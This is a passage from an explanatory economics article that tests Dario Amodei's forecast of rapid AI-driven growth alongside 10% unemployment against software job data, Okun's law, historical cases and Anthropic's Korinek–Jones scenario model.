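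Other executives with a similar interest in selling AI disagree with Amodei. Sam Altman, who sells a very similar product, now plays down the danger to jobs. Huang, who sells the chips that both companies need, says AI will create jobs. Because their predictions differ so much, the wish to sell AI does not explain much about any of them.

Amodei can also point to money his company gave up. He told Chang that cutting off access to Claude in China had cost several hundred million dollars, and that holding back Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, had hurt Anthropic commercially. This suggests he will sometimes put his beliefs ahead of revenue, but both decisions concerned security rather than jobs, and announcing that a model is too dangerous to release is also good publicity. His most potentially costly step on jobs so far was proposing a tax on AI companies in June, which Anthropic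 won't have to pay until a government adopts it.

Some evidence fits the marketing theory. The warnings bring Anthropic attention, and saying that something "could" happen, without giving a date, carries little risk of embarrassment. Amodei also sounded more hopeful in front of bankers in May. Overall, though, his Davos statement fits sincere belief better than a sales pitch. Belief and financial interest are hard to separate because people who expect AI to be extraordinarily powerful are the most likely to start an AI company, so the belief may have come before the financial interest.

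Amodei could be sincere and still be wrong. He was presumably sincere in his forecast about 90% of code too, and he misjudged the rest of the economy because he was looking at it from inside Anthropic. His financial interest does not prove him wrong either, and his critics have interests of their own. Huang sells AI chips, which Amodei wants to keep out of China, and Nvidia is also one of Anthropic's backers. Sacks is a venture capitalist who worked for an administration that wanted AI to advance quickly. Dismissing every forecast from someone with a stake would exclude theirs as well as his, without showing what will happen to unemployment.

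Amodei's motives matter most when he describes what Anthropic's models will soon be able to do, because he sees them before release and outsiders have to take his word. He has no such advantage in predicting how many people employers across the country will hire, and he gave no calculation for his 10%. The executive in CNN's soda comparison sounds absurd because everyone already knows that soda cannot take people's jobs, so the comparison doesn't help settle whether AI can.

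## How more capable AI could lead to fewer jobs

Several things have to happen before better AI puts anyone out of work. AI has to become able to do a task, and employers have to start using it. It then has to replace some of the worker's effort, so that each worker produces more. Even then, employers need fewer people only if demand for the product grows more slowly than output per worker.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) turns almost the same steps into a model of the whole economy. The model starts from the number of tasks AI affects, how widely firms use it, the gain on each task, the balance between automation and augmentation, and the number of new tasks that appear for people. The paper attaches no probabilities to its scenarios, which is sensible because most of these inputs are hard to measure. Anthropic's research institute published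 the paper, and Peter McCrory, the company's head of economics, co-wrote it.

Software engineering, Amodei's own example, is the best place to check the steps. Federal Reserve Board economists Crane and Soto (2026) point out in *AI and Coder Employment* that computer and mathematical occupations accounted for 3.4% of the American workforce but more than a third of the queries in Anthropic's first report on how people use Claude. They expect any large effect of AI on employment to appear among programmers first.

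### What AI can do

Amodei's main evidence at Davos was that some engineers at Anthropic only edit what Claude writes. According to Chiang, Amodei also said in the Journal interview that his staff had built Claude Cowork in a week and a half, almost entirely with Claude Opus. On the panel with Hassabis that day, he said the engineers also do "the things around" the code.

Amodei said on the panel that a model might do "most, maybe all" of a software engineer's work within six to 12 months, but he began the forecast with "I don't know", according to the World Economic Forum transcript. Shontell reported that engineers were "six to 12 months from being obsolete", a much stronger claim that skips most of the steps above. A model could do most of an engineer's present tasks while the engineer stays busy with the rest, or with more projects.

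The window for Amodei's prediction runs from 20 July 2026 to 20 January 2027. By December 2026 the best models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies. So he was about right on "most", at least for writing code at companies like his own. "Maybe all" looks unlikely with about six weeks left, since technology companies were still advertising for engineers in November.

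Hassabis said one reason programming came first is that code, like mathematics, is easier to automate, partly because people can verify the output. A chemist, by contrast, may have to make and test a new compound to find out whether a prediction was right. Hassabis thought coming up with the question or hypothesis was much harder still. AI may therefore be slower to take over tasks with no quick check.

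Economists usually measure capability as exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI can do or is observed doing. These estimates are rough. Crane and Soto compared a measure built on GPT-4's judgments of what AI could do with one built on actual use of Claude. About a fifth of employment fell in the most exposed group under each measure, but only about half of that employment was in both groups. Both groups included nearly all programmers.

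The official task lists behind these measures also have odd gaps. The Department of Labor's list for software developers includes designing software and meeting clients but gives the impression that they do only a little coding. Crane and Soto had to override the list to count developers as coders. An exposure score can help identify where AI might be useful, but it is a poor guide to how many jobs will be lost.

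### How many employers use it

About 18% of American firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025, according to Census Bureau survey data in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the U.S. Economy* (Allen, 2026). A year later the share was a quarter, and above 60% among computing and publishing firms, Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). Gallup found in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) that 53% of employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter, but only 16% used it daily.

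None of these figures measures how much work AI does. A firm counts as a user whether AI has taken over its whole customer service department or one employee drafts letters with a chatbot. According to a survey cited in *AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior* (Liu and Webber, 2026), more than half of working-age Americans had used generative AI by August 2025, but use outside work was still more common than use at work.

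Korinek and colleagues model AI adoption one piece of work at a time. Lawyers review some contracts with AI and others without it, and in the model each review goes to the person or the machine, whichever is cheaper. AI tends to cost more where the work is worth more. Its use is usually charged by the amount of text, and in the June 2026 edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) found that marketing managers earn roughly twice as much as editors and that conversations about the managers' tasks used about 2.5 times as much text.

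Slow adoption can delay capable AI's effect on jobs for years. Amodei's 2025 forecast about AI writing 90% of code was wrong because of it. By late 2026, slow adoption was limiting AI's effects much less in software than in the rest of the economy.

### Automation and augmentation

The Economic Index sorts conversations with Claude into automation and augmentation, based on how people work with it. A conversation counts as automation if the user hands over a task, such as translating a document, and then gives little further input or only sends back corrections. It counts as augmentation if the user is learning something, developing work with Claude or asking for feedback on their work.

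In the January 2026 edition, Anthropic found that augmentation had risen to just over half of conversations on Claude.ai, its website for individual users. Automation dominated where companies connect their own software directly to Claude, as expected when a program sends the requests.

The June edition gives no overall split, but it does show that how much people delegate depends on the tool. Anthropic rated how many decisions people left to Claude on a scale from one to five, and the average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork. About two-thirds of the gap came from people leaving more decisions to Claude on the same kinds of task. For instance, producing a blog post typically took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat or Cowork, but a single instruction in Claude Code. If people keep moving from chat to agents, automation will probably grow even if models don't improve.

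However, Anthropic also found that in conversations about the tasks of better-paid occupations, Claude wrote more in each reply, but users also took about 1.5 times as many turns as in conversations about the lowest-paid work. Anthropic suggests that this looks more like AI augmenting workers than replacing them, because the person stays involved in the most valuable work.

All of this data comes from Anthropic, which sells Claude and also uses it to classify the conversations, and none of it covers competitors' customers. The bigger problem is that augmentation can eliminate jobs too. If AI helps each of ten engineers work twice as fast and the company has no extra work for them, it needs only five. Crane and Soto treat coding assistants as tools that help programmers, but still think employment could fall if demand for code doesn't grow enough.

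Claude users seem less worried than this might suggest. Anthropic surveyed about 9,700 of them and compared their answers with their usage. More than a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their work tasks within a year, but only 10% thought they were likely to lose their own job. Those who automated the most were the most optimistic about their pay and prospects. The respondents were not typical workers, since roughly 30% were in computer and mathematical occupations, compared with 4% of American employees. People who lost their jobs to AI may also have had little reason to keep using Claude, so the survey could have missed them.

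### Amdahl's law and output per worker

Suppose an engineer takes 40 hours to make a program, and AI learns to do 90% of the work. That leaves four hours for the engineer. If the AI's part takes none of the engineer's time, the engineer can now make ten programs in 40 hours.

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, explains why the gain stops there. Speeding up part of a process helps only until the rest takes all the time. Making the AI a thousand times faster would not produce an eleventh program, because the engineer would still need four hours for each one. According to Lichtenberg, Amodei cited the law at his May briefing alongside the Jevons effect. At Davos he had described an example of the law without naming it, saying that AI could write the code for better AI but could not speed up everything else, such as making chips.

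Tenfold is an upper limit. If checking takes ten minutes for each hour of work the AI takes over, the 36 automated hours still take the engineer six hours to check. Each program then takes ten hours, and output rises only fourfold. The share of code that AI writes can therefore be a very misleading measure of productivity. Among the Claude users Anthropic surveyed, 86% said that AI made them faster, but feeling faster is weak evidence of how much more each person produces for an employer.

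The remaining human work may also shift to different workers. Product managers decide what software should do, and that decision could become the bottleneck once writing the code takes little effort. *State of the tech job market* (Rachitsky, 2026) reports that openings for product managers at technology companies had grown 56% since the start of 2023, compared with 43% for engineers. This fits the theory, though actual hiring of product managers did not grow.

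### The Jevons effect and demand

William Stanley Jevons, a 19th-century British economist, noticed that Britain burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient, because people found many new uses for cheaper steam power. The same could happen with demand for software engineers. If each program needs a tenth of the labor, it can sell for much less, and customers may want so many more programs that companies hire more engineers.

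The number of engineers a company needs is the amount of software its customers want divided by the amount each engineer can produce. Starting from 100 engineers, the result depends on both:

| Demand for software | Engineers needed if each produces ten times as much | Engineers needed if each produces four times as much |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 10 | 25 |
| Three times as high | 30 | 75 |
| Four times as high | 40 | 100 |
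| Ten times as high | 100 | 250 |

If output per engineer rises tenfold, demand must also rise tenfold for a company to keep all 100 of its engineers. If demand only triples, the company needs 30 engineers and cuts 70 jobs. This is a small version of the combination of rapid growth and job losses that Amodei described at Davos, although the effect on the whole economy also depends on whether the other 70 engineers find work elsewhere.

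Economists call demand elastic if a price cut increases total spending. If the price of software falls by 90% and sales triple, customers spend only 30% as much on it as before, which matches the 30 remaining engineers. This assumes that the price falls by the same percentage as the labor needed to produce the software. A company with few competitors could keep its prices high and take the savings as profit, and demand would then barely rise. Amodei told Tucker that nobody knows what will protect companies from competition once software is cheap.

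Demand also takes time to grow. Crane and Soto think a large demand response is more likely in the long run than the short run, because businesses need time to adapt and develop new products. If AI raised output tenfold in two years and demand took ten to catch up, there would be years of job losses even though the Jevons effect eventually worked. Amodei made a similar point in May when he said that companies can either "do the same thing with less resources", which leads to layoffs, or do more with what they have, which "requires creativity".

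As AI does more of engineers' work, demand for software has to grow more to keep them all employed. If AI does 95% of the job, each engineer can produce up to 20 times as much, so demand has to rise twentyfold. At 99%, it has to rise a hundredfold. At 100%, no increase in demand would help, because more software would not require more engineers. Amodei said at Davos that engineers who do only 10% of the work still have a job, or can "take a level up", but that this is "not going to last forever". The Jevons effect protects workers only while some part of the work needs a person. After that, their jobs would depend on new tasks.

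### What happened to software jobs

Crane and Soto have the most careful estimate of programmers' employment up to the beginning of 2026. They define coders as everyone in an occupation where programming is an important skill, about 3.7% of American workers, and compare how fast the number of coders grew before and after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. It grew by about 4.9% a year before then, and growth has been about 3.9 percentage points lower since, or around 1% a year.

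Some of this could reflect trouble in the industries that employ coders. To allow for that, Crane and Soto estimate how many coders there would have been if coders had stayed the same share of each industry's workforce. About three points of the slowdown remain after this adjustment, so companies did shift away from coders relative to other workers.

It is less certain that AI was the reason. ChatGPT could do very little of an engineer's job in 2022, and the slowdown followed a surge of hiring during the pandemic. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, notes that vacancies in the occupations most exposed to AI began falling before ChatGPT came out. Crane and Soto still find a slowdown of 3.3 points when they leave out 2022 and 2023, which makes the exact starting date less important. Even so, coder employment stayed fairly close to its 2016 to 2019 trend. AI probably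 explains part of the slowdown, but not necessarily most of it.

More recent data show that US software postings on Indeed rose almost 15% between the launch of Claude Code in February 2025 and mid-2026, while postings for all jobs fell 7%. Senior roles accounted for 71% of the increase in the year to May 2026, and Fortune (2026) reports that more than 47% of software postings in April mentioned AI. If AI were simply replacing engineers, companies would be unlikely to advertise for more of them as the tools became good at the job.

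The recovery was partial, though, and most of it had happened by late February 2026. FRED's *Software Development Job Postings on Indeed in the United States* (2026), a data series from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, shows postings at 71% of their pre-pandemic level on 27 February and 72% on 1 May. In June, Indeed reported that software postings were still 27.5% below their pre-pandemic level.

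Rachitsky's figures, published in November and based on private data from more than 9,000 technology companies worldwide, show that growth in open engineering roles slowed from 29% in 2024 to 15% in 2025 and 2.5% in the latest year. There were also fewer open roles than in March. US companies hired about 113,000 software engineers in the 12 months to April 2026, less than half the 2022 peak of 239,000. Rachitsky suggests that good engineers have become harder to find, since openings rose while hiring fell. Companies may also be advertising jobs they are in no hurry to fill. Low hiring doesn't necessarily mean that fewer engineers are employed, because companies also hire less when fewer people leave.

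Few experienced technology workers were unemployed in July 2026. The unemployment rate for technology occupations was 2.8%, against 4.3% nationally, according to an analysis by the trade association CompTIA in CBINEWS's *美国就业市场整体下滑，但科技行业逆势增岗，软件开发岗最多* (2026). Yet employment in those occupations fell by about 26,000 that month. CBINEWS interprets this as a sign that people who lost technology jobs were quickly finding new ones. But some may have found jobs outside technology or stopped looking, which would also have kept the unemployment rate low.

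Newcomers fared worse. Hollingsworth and Forster (2026) report in *As the coding boom fades, computer science grads focus on AI skills* that unemployment among recent computer science and computer engineering graduates was around 7.1%, partly because so many students had chosen those subjects during the coding boom. Looking at a longer period in *The data does not show mass unemployment*, the computer scientist Daniel Lemire (2026) found little sign of damage to the profession as a whole. He notes that the United States had more software developers as a share of its population in 2025 than in 2021, and that their average pay had risen slightly to about $148,000.

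This is far from what the simplest version of Amodei's argument implies. If AI did 90% of every engineer's job and demand for software stayed the same, nine in ten engineers would be out of work. Either output per engineer has risen much less than the amount of AI-written code suggests, or demand for software has grown nearly as fast as output. Employment figures alone don't show which. If productivity has barely risen because most companies still use AI badly, the largest job losses could be yet to come. Engineers are safer if demand has been keeping up with large productivity gains, at least until AI can do nearly the whole job.

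### From software to other office work

Software employs too few people to produce 10% unemployment by itself. The November 2021 figures used earlier imply about 5.7 million coders. If half of them lost their jobs and kept looking for work, US unemployment would rise from 4.2% to 6.0%, or to 7.8% if all of them did.

Amodei's figure therefore requires large losses in other cognitive work. If Hassabis is right about verification, AI may take longer to become capable of most of a manager's or lawyer's work than most of a programmer's. The experienced workers in Anthropic's survey also tended to say that AI lacks judgment and cannot build trust or manage people. Some jobs may keep their value because customers want a human touch. Amodei was unsure how many, and said "we may find out" in the market.

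Rising demand could protect these jobs less than it protects jobs in software. Lichtenberg gives the example of legal services, where lower prices might bring in clients who previously could not afford a lawyer. But a business that can have its contracts reviewed for a tenth of the price will not necessarily sign ten times as many contracts.

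## Whether fast growth and 10% unemployment can occur together

Unemployment usually falls when an economy grows quickly. The American economist Arthur Okun measured the relationship in 1962, and economists now call it Okun's law, although it is a statistical pattern whose numbers vary between countries and decades. A common version for the United States is:

Change in the unemployment rate = −0.5 × (GDP growth − normal growth)

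Okun's law predicts that unemployment falls by about half a percentage point for each point of annual GDP growth above the normal rate, which is the rate at which unemployment stays the same, currently about 2%. If GDP grows by 5% in a year, unemployment should fall by 1.5 points. At 10% growth it should fall by four points, which would take the June 2026 rate of 4.2% almost to zero. For the United States to have both fast growth and 10% unemployment, as Amodei described at Davos, unemployment would have to rise by almost six points when Okun's law predicts a fall.

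### Why automation could break the pattern

GDP growth is roughly the growth in employment plus the growth in output per worker. In an ordinary boom, customers buy more and companies hire people to meet the demand. Automation could instead raise output per worker so fast that companies produce more with fewer people.

If US unemployment rose from 4.2% to 10% over four years while the labor force grew by a third of a percent a year, employment would shrink by about 1.2% a year. For GDP to grow by 5% a year at the same time, output per worker would have to rise by 6.3% a year. For GDP to grow by 10%, it would have to rise by 11.4%. The long-run American average is about 2%. Amodei was right that the combination is logically possible, but it would require productivity to grow roughly three to six times as fast as usual.

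### Whether it has happened before

Amodei also said that this had never happened. If he meant only the two numbers, official figures show that he was wrong. The US economy grew very fast in the middle of the Great Depression, when unemployment was far above 10%:

| Year | US GDP growth | US unemployment |
|---|---|---|
| 1934 | 10.8% | 21.7% |
| 1935 | 8.9% | 20.1% |
| 1936 | 12.9% | 16.9% |
| 1937 | 5.1% | 14.3% |

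The growth figures come from the Bureau of Economic Analysis. The unemployment figures are historical estimates published by the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and they count people on government work-relief programs as unemployed. In 1976, the economist Michael Darby counted those people as employed and got much lower rates, including 9.9% for 1936. That is almost exactly Amodei's 10%, and the economy grew even faster that year than he described.

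Ireland is a more recent example. Its GDP grew by nearly 10% in 1995 and more than 7% in 1996, and unemployment was about 12% in both years. Irish GDP includes the profits of foreign companies operating there, so it overstates how fast Irish incomes rose, but they did rise fast. The United States came close in 1983, with growth of 4.6% and average unemployment of 9.6%.

Double-digit growth is also fairly common in poorer countries adopting technology from richer ones, as a participant points out in *The Great Inflection?*, Asterisk's debate about AI and explosive growth. A rich country that already uses the best technology can't grow this way.

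In all of these cases, unemployment was already high and the boom was bringing it down, as Okun's law predicts. Amodei was describing a boom that pushes unemployment up, which the United States has not had since modern records began in 1948. In every calendar year when GDP grew by 5% or more, average unemployment was lower than the year before. The closest case is 1992, when GDP grew by 3.5% and average unemployment rose from 6.8% to 7.5%, largely because of the preceding recession.

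### How a model can produce both

Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, published in September 2026, is the most detailed attempt to work out whether AI could cause such a boom. Its authors have a stake in the answer. Anton Korinek leads Anthropic's research on the economics of transformative AI. Charles Jones has been a paid Anthropic employee, on leave from Stanford, since 30 June, according to the author's note in *AI与我们的经济未来* (Jones 2026), a Chinese translation of one of his journal articles. The paper is still useful because it sets out every equation and assumption, so readers can change the ones they doubt.

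Korinek and colleagues treat the economy as a very large number of tasks, each done by people or by capital (machines and software). They sort workers into those who do cognitive work, 62.4% of American workers in 2025, and everyone else, such as builders, drivers and cooks. The model assumes that AI cannot do any of the second group's work.

When AI takes over cognitive tasks, output rises and employers need fewer cognitive workers. Other workers' labor becomes more valuable, because a richer economy wants more of it and AI can't supply it. If AI speeds up the design of buildings, for example, developers may start more projects and need more construction workers. In the model, enough cognitive workers eventually move into these other jobs for everyone to have work again, and unemployment comes from the time this takes.

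Part of the delay comes from wage rigidity, meaning that wages fall slowly when demand for workers falls. If cognitive workers' pay dropped at once to the level at which employers still wanted all of them, nobody would have to lose a job. Korinek and colleagues assume that pay closes only half of the gap to that level each year. In the meantime, employers first stop replacing people who leave, normally about 0.6% of cognitive workers a month, and then lay off any remaining workers they no longer want.

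The other part is the search for a new kind of job. From 2010 to 2019, only 19% of unemployed cognitive workers who found a job found it outside cognitive work. The share was 28% for sales and office workers but only 10% for managers and professionals. The paper assumes that switching will be even harder if AI puts many people out of work at once, because they will all be looking for the same jobs.

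The two groups are crude. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, an interactive version of the model, suggests that coders and call center workers might have to become electricians or nurses. But the paper counts health professionals as cognitive workers, so registered nurses are in the group whose jobs AI is supposed to threaten.

### The formula for lost cognitive jobs

A simplified equation in the paper gives the number of workers who eventually have to switch groups:

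Rise in other jobs ≈ (1 − ρ) × ψ × m × d + (1 − σ) × (1 − ψ) × m × d × a

Fall in cognitive jobs ≈ 0.6 × rise in other jobs

Here *m* is the share of the economy's tasks that AI can affect, and *d* is the share of that work people use AI for, so *m* × *d* is the share of all work involving AI. Of that work, AI automates a share ψ (psi) and augments the rest. For each task it automates, ρ (rho) new tasks appear for people. The productivity gain on each task is *a*, measured as a logarithm, so 0.45 means about 57%. The 0.6 reflects the smaller size of the other group, so a 10% rise in that group corresponds to only a 6% fall in cognitive jobs.

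The last symbol, σ (sigma), measures how strongly demand responds when a task becomes cheaper. Korinek and colleagues set it at 0.5, so when AI makes a task 10% cheaper, customers buy only about 5% more of it. That assumption rules out a Jevons effect on individual tasks. With σ above 1, the second half of the formula would turn negative, and AI that helps workers would create cognitive jobs. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that published estimates fall on both sides of 1.

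In the substantial scenario, the middle of the paper's three, AI can affect 30% of tasks and people use it for 40% of that work, so AI is involved in 12% of all work. It automates three quarters of that 12%, and one new task appears for every four automated. The first half of the formula is 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.12, or 0.068. The second is 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.12 × 0.45, or 0.007. Other jobs therefore have to grow by about 7.4%, and cognitive jobs have to shrink by about 4.5%.

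| Assumption for 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can affect (*m*) | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work using AI (*d*) | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share automated (ψ) | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks per automated task (ρ) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Gain per task (*a*) | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Fall in cognitive jobs, by the formula | 0.8% | 4.5% | 17% |

The simplified equation is too low when changes are large. The exact version gives a fall of about 23% in the extreme scenario.

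In all three scenarios, AI is involved in only 1.4% of the economy's work in mid-2026, an estimate based on Claude usage and a Census Bureau survey of firms. That share would have to grow about ninefold in three and a half years to reach the substantial scenario, and more than twentyfold to reach the extreme one.

### The results for 2030

| Result at the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
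|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Cognitive jobs, change since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Cognitive pay, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other pay, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |

Without AI, growth would be 2% and unemployment 3.8%. Okun's law fails in the model. In the substantial scenario, unemployment rises by 0.8 points, whereas under the formula at the start of this section it would fall by 1.7 points. In the extreme scenario, it rises by eight points, which puts it above the highest annual averages after the 2008 financial crisis (just under 10%) and during the pandemic (about 8%).

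None of the scenarios matches Amodei's Davos figures. In the substantial scenario, growth is within his range of 5 to 10%, but unemployment is close to normal, partly because cognitive employment shrinks by only about 1% a year. More than 7% of cognitive workers normally leave their jobs each year, so most employers could cut back by hiring less. In the extreme scenario, unemployment passes 10%, but growth is well above his range.

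The extreme scenario is closer to Amodei's Davos remarks if growth is averaged over the whole period. GDP rises by 40% between mid-2026 and the start of 2030, or about 10% a year. The scenario fits some of his other remarks better. His January essay mentioned growth of 10–20%, and *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026) cites a February New York Times interview in which he said 10–15%.

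### What would give 10% unemployment at 5 to 10% growth

The paper doesn't examine this combination, but its results allow an estimate. A straight line between its substantial and extreme scenarios puts unemployment at about 8% when growth is 10%, and at 10% only when growth is nearly 13%. These numbers are approximate because the model isn't linear.

The two figures come closer together if wages adjust more slowly. Korinek and colleagues also ran the scenarios with cognitive pay closing only a tenth of the gap each year, instead of half. Unemployment was 5.2% in the substantial scenario and 15.2% in the extreme one, and GDP was a little lower in both. If growth falls in proportion to GDP, a straight line between the two scenarios reaches 10% unemployment at about 9.5% growth. At that point, AI would be doing roughly a fifth of the economy's work.

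AI that replaces people without saving much money would have a similar effect. In the formula, job losses depend mostly on how many tasks AI automates and hardly at all on the gain from each task. Lowering that gain from 0.80 to 0.30 in the extreme scenario reduces the fall in cognitive jobs only from 17% to 16.5%, but it makes the rise in GDP about a quarter smaller under the paper's matching formula for output. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call such tools "so-so technologies". One example would be a self-checkout machine that replaces a cashier but is barely cheaper.

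The lower end of Amodei's growth range is harder to combine with 10% unemployment. A footnote covers a case with the substantial scenario's AI but the extreme scenario's disruption: AI automates 90% of the work it is used for, no new tasks appear, and capital is scarce. GDP is then 7.2% higher than without AI, which suggests growth of about 5%. The footnote doesn't give the unemployment rate, but by the exact version of the formula it could not be much above 8%, even if none of the displaced workers had found another job. To reach 10%, AI would have to take over considerably more work while saving even less on each task.

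The upper half of Amodei's range is therefore more plausible, and it requires both rapid adoption and pay that hardly adjusts. With every control in the interactive version set to its extreme, the economy in 2030 is 50% larger than today and unemployment is nearly 30%, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic Builds Model to Predict Economy in 2030*. The model can produce very high unemployment, but usually only when growth is faster than Amodei's Davos figures.

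### Low pay instead of unemployment

The assumption about wages changes the unemployment rate more than anything else the authors tested. These are their results for the extreme scenario, with the same AI in every row:

| How quickly cognitive pay adjusts | Unemployment | Cognitive pay, compared with no AI | Other pay, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 3.1% | −42.2% | +70.1% |
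| Half of the gap each year | 11.9% | −11.5% | +33.6% |
| A quarter of the gap each year | 13.9% | −2.9% | +25.8% |
| A tenth of the gap each year | 15.2% | +2.8% | +21.1% |

If pay adjusts immediately, unemployment is lower than it would have been without AI, and cognitive employment falls by only 1.3%. Almost everyone keeps working because employers can pay them much less. An office worker earning $100,000 in mid-2026 would earn about $61,000 in 2030, after allowing for the modest raises they would otherwise have had. Amodei's warning would look completely wrong if judged only by the unemployment rate.

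Real wages are somewhere in between. Employers rarely cut the pay of people who stay in their jobs, which points towards the bottom rows. But people who lose a job and find another typically earn 10 to 20% less, and new hires' pay closely follows market conditions. Korinek and colleagues chose the middle value, half a year's gap, partly because pay cuts became more common in 2009 and 2020, and they admit that economists don't agree on a figure.

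Workers as a whole could also end up with low pay. In the extreme scenario, the labor share (the part of national income paid to workers) falls from 60% to 45%. GDP is about a third higher, so workers together earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI, and capital owners receive the entire gain. The average wage still rises by 9.7% because fewer people are working. If companies found it harder to build the extra computers and data centers they need, the owners of existing ones could charge more for them. In the least flexible case, the average wage is 9.2% lower than without AI.

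### What the public's answers imply

Korinek and colleagues also asked the public for its assumptions. In August 2026 the polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 American adults on what AI will be able to do by 2030, how much people will use it, how much time it will save, whether it will work alone, and how long a displaced worker will need to find a different kind of job. The researchers then put each person's answers into the model.

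The median result was GDP growth of 5.3% and unemployment of 4.6%, very close to the substantial scenario. For the middle half of respondents, growth ranged from 3 to 10% and unemployment only from 4 to 6%. Respondents did not have to predict unemployment directly, so someone who fears mass layoffs could still have given answers that imply 5% unemployment.

The results calculated from the survey match the substantial scenario partly because they use that scenario's values for wage rigidity, new tasks and the supply of capital, which the survey did not cover. Only 3,259 people answered every question needed for the calculation. The typical cognitive worker's answers implied that AI would be capable of 71% of cognitive work by 2030, but the same group expected it to be capable of only 27% of their own work.

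### Who would buy the output

The model has no recessions, so it leaves out the most common cause of 10% unemployment. It also assumes companies can sell everything they produce. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy*, objects that workers who lose their jobs or income would normally spend less, which would cause further damage. The paper that presents the model makes the same point and says the model cannot produce this kind of spiral.

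Weak spending matters for Amodei's claim because it would raise unemployment and reduce growth at the same time. A mild shortfall could turn the extreme scenario into something like his Davos figures, while a severe one would end the boom. In the severe case described in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, most people can't afford what companies produce, and those who can already have all they want. Companies then cut production and investment, and the economy shrinks even though AI has made it capable of producing more.

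In the extreme scenario, workers as a group could buy about as much as they could have without AI. The extra third of GDP would have to go to capital owners, investment such as new data centers, the government or foreign customers. Very heavy investment could absorb a lot of it for a few years. Fast growth with high unemployment is therefore more believable as a temporary phase than a permanent condition, unless the government transfers some of the gains to people who would spend them.

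A widely discussed scenario from Citrini Research, a firm that writes for investors, combines 10.2% unemployment with much less growth. *Citrini's Scenario Is a Great but Deeply Flawed Thought* summarizes it as AI destroying white-collar jobs and company profits, followed by a large fall in spending and a chain of financial failures. Apart from being caused by AI, this resembles an ordinary slump.

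Other omissions also make the model too optimistic about jobs. It leaves out advances in robotics, so physical work is always available to people who leave office jobs. Workers who switch earn the normal wage of their new group immediately, although a former lawyer would probably start as an apprentice electrician on low pay.

However, the model may overstate the official unemployment rate because nobody in it gives up looking for work. If half the additional unemployed in the extreme scenario left the labor force, the rate would be about 8.2% instead of 11.9%. The model also omits government help for displaced workers and the demand for construction workers from building data centers, which several outside reviewers wanted the authors to acknowledge more clearly.

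### What other economists made of it

Korinek and colleagues say that current data cannot rule out any of the three scenarios. The scenarios diverge almost entirely after 2027, so a calm labor market in 2026 is consistent even with the extreme one. In Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, Korinek said that the next year or two should show how quickly AI's abilities, use and productivity gains are growing.

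Eighteen economists from outside the project, including Acemoglu, Restrepo and David Autor, commented on a draft. Anthropic did not ask them to endorse the conclusions, and it lists several unresolved criticisms. Some reviewers thought the extreme scenario was better described as a thought experiment. Others thought the modest one understated effects that are already visible. More than one believed AI could speed up scientific and technical progress much more than the model allows, which would raise growth further.

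The most important criticism of Amodei's claim is that occupations exposed to AI might grow. The model rules this out by setting σ at 0.5 and moving people out of cognitive work in every scenario. It therefore shows how much unemployment would follow if AI reduced the demand for cognitive workers, but it isn't evidence that AI will reduce that demand.

Ben Moll, one of the reviewers, doubts the growth figures. He and Alex Imas argue that AI's abilities will continue to improve explosively, but that growth above 10% is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They consider 4–5% a more reasonable baseline and point out that Anthropic's own model reaches double-digit growth only in its extreme scenario. In the model, growth of about 5% is accompanied by unemployment of about 4.6%. If they are right about growth, 10% unemployment would probably require something other than the model's job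 displacement, such as a recession.

Moll has also bet on this view. In August he and the investor Andrew Ho staked a total of $240,000 against $60,000 that US GDP per person will not grow by 15% or more in a single year by the end of 2033, according to Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). The other side, which includes the philosopher William MacAskill, breaks even on average if the chance of such growth is 20%. The threshold is close to the growth rate that the model reaches by 2030 in the extreme scenario.

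Even Jones, who helped build the model, has been cautious about timing. In his journal article, he compares the economy to a chain whose weakest links are the tasks that only people can do. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), he expects AI to add only modestly to growth in the medium term. Jones thinks growth could exceed 5% a year if AI eventually automates nearly all of those tasks, but he is writing about decades, while Amodei's warning about job losses covers only the period to 2030.

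## Why AI developers and economists expect different outcomes

Jones disagrees with Amodei largely about timing. But many economists expect much milder effects on growth and jobs than Amodei does, even when researchers ask them to assume that AI will outperform people at most tasks by 2030.

### The case in *The Adolescence of Technology*

Amodei's January 2026 essay starts from what he calls powerful AI, which is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can do anything a person can do on a computer, and works alone for as long as it needs to, in many copies at once. The blogger thezvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, quotes the passage in which Amodei asks readers to imagine 50 million people this capable appearing in about 2027. Amodei thought powerful AI could be only one or two years away, "although it could also be considerably further out".

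AI has improved steadily for a decade. If that continues, Amodei wrote, it "cannot possibly be more than a few years" before AI is better than people at "essentially everything", as Axios quotes him. AI is also speeding up its own development. Within one or two years, one generation of AI may be able to build the next without human help, according to a passage Lockwood reproduces.

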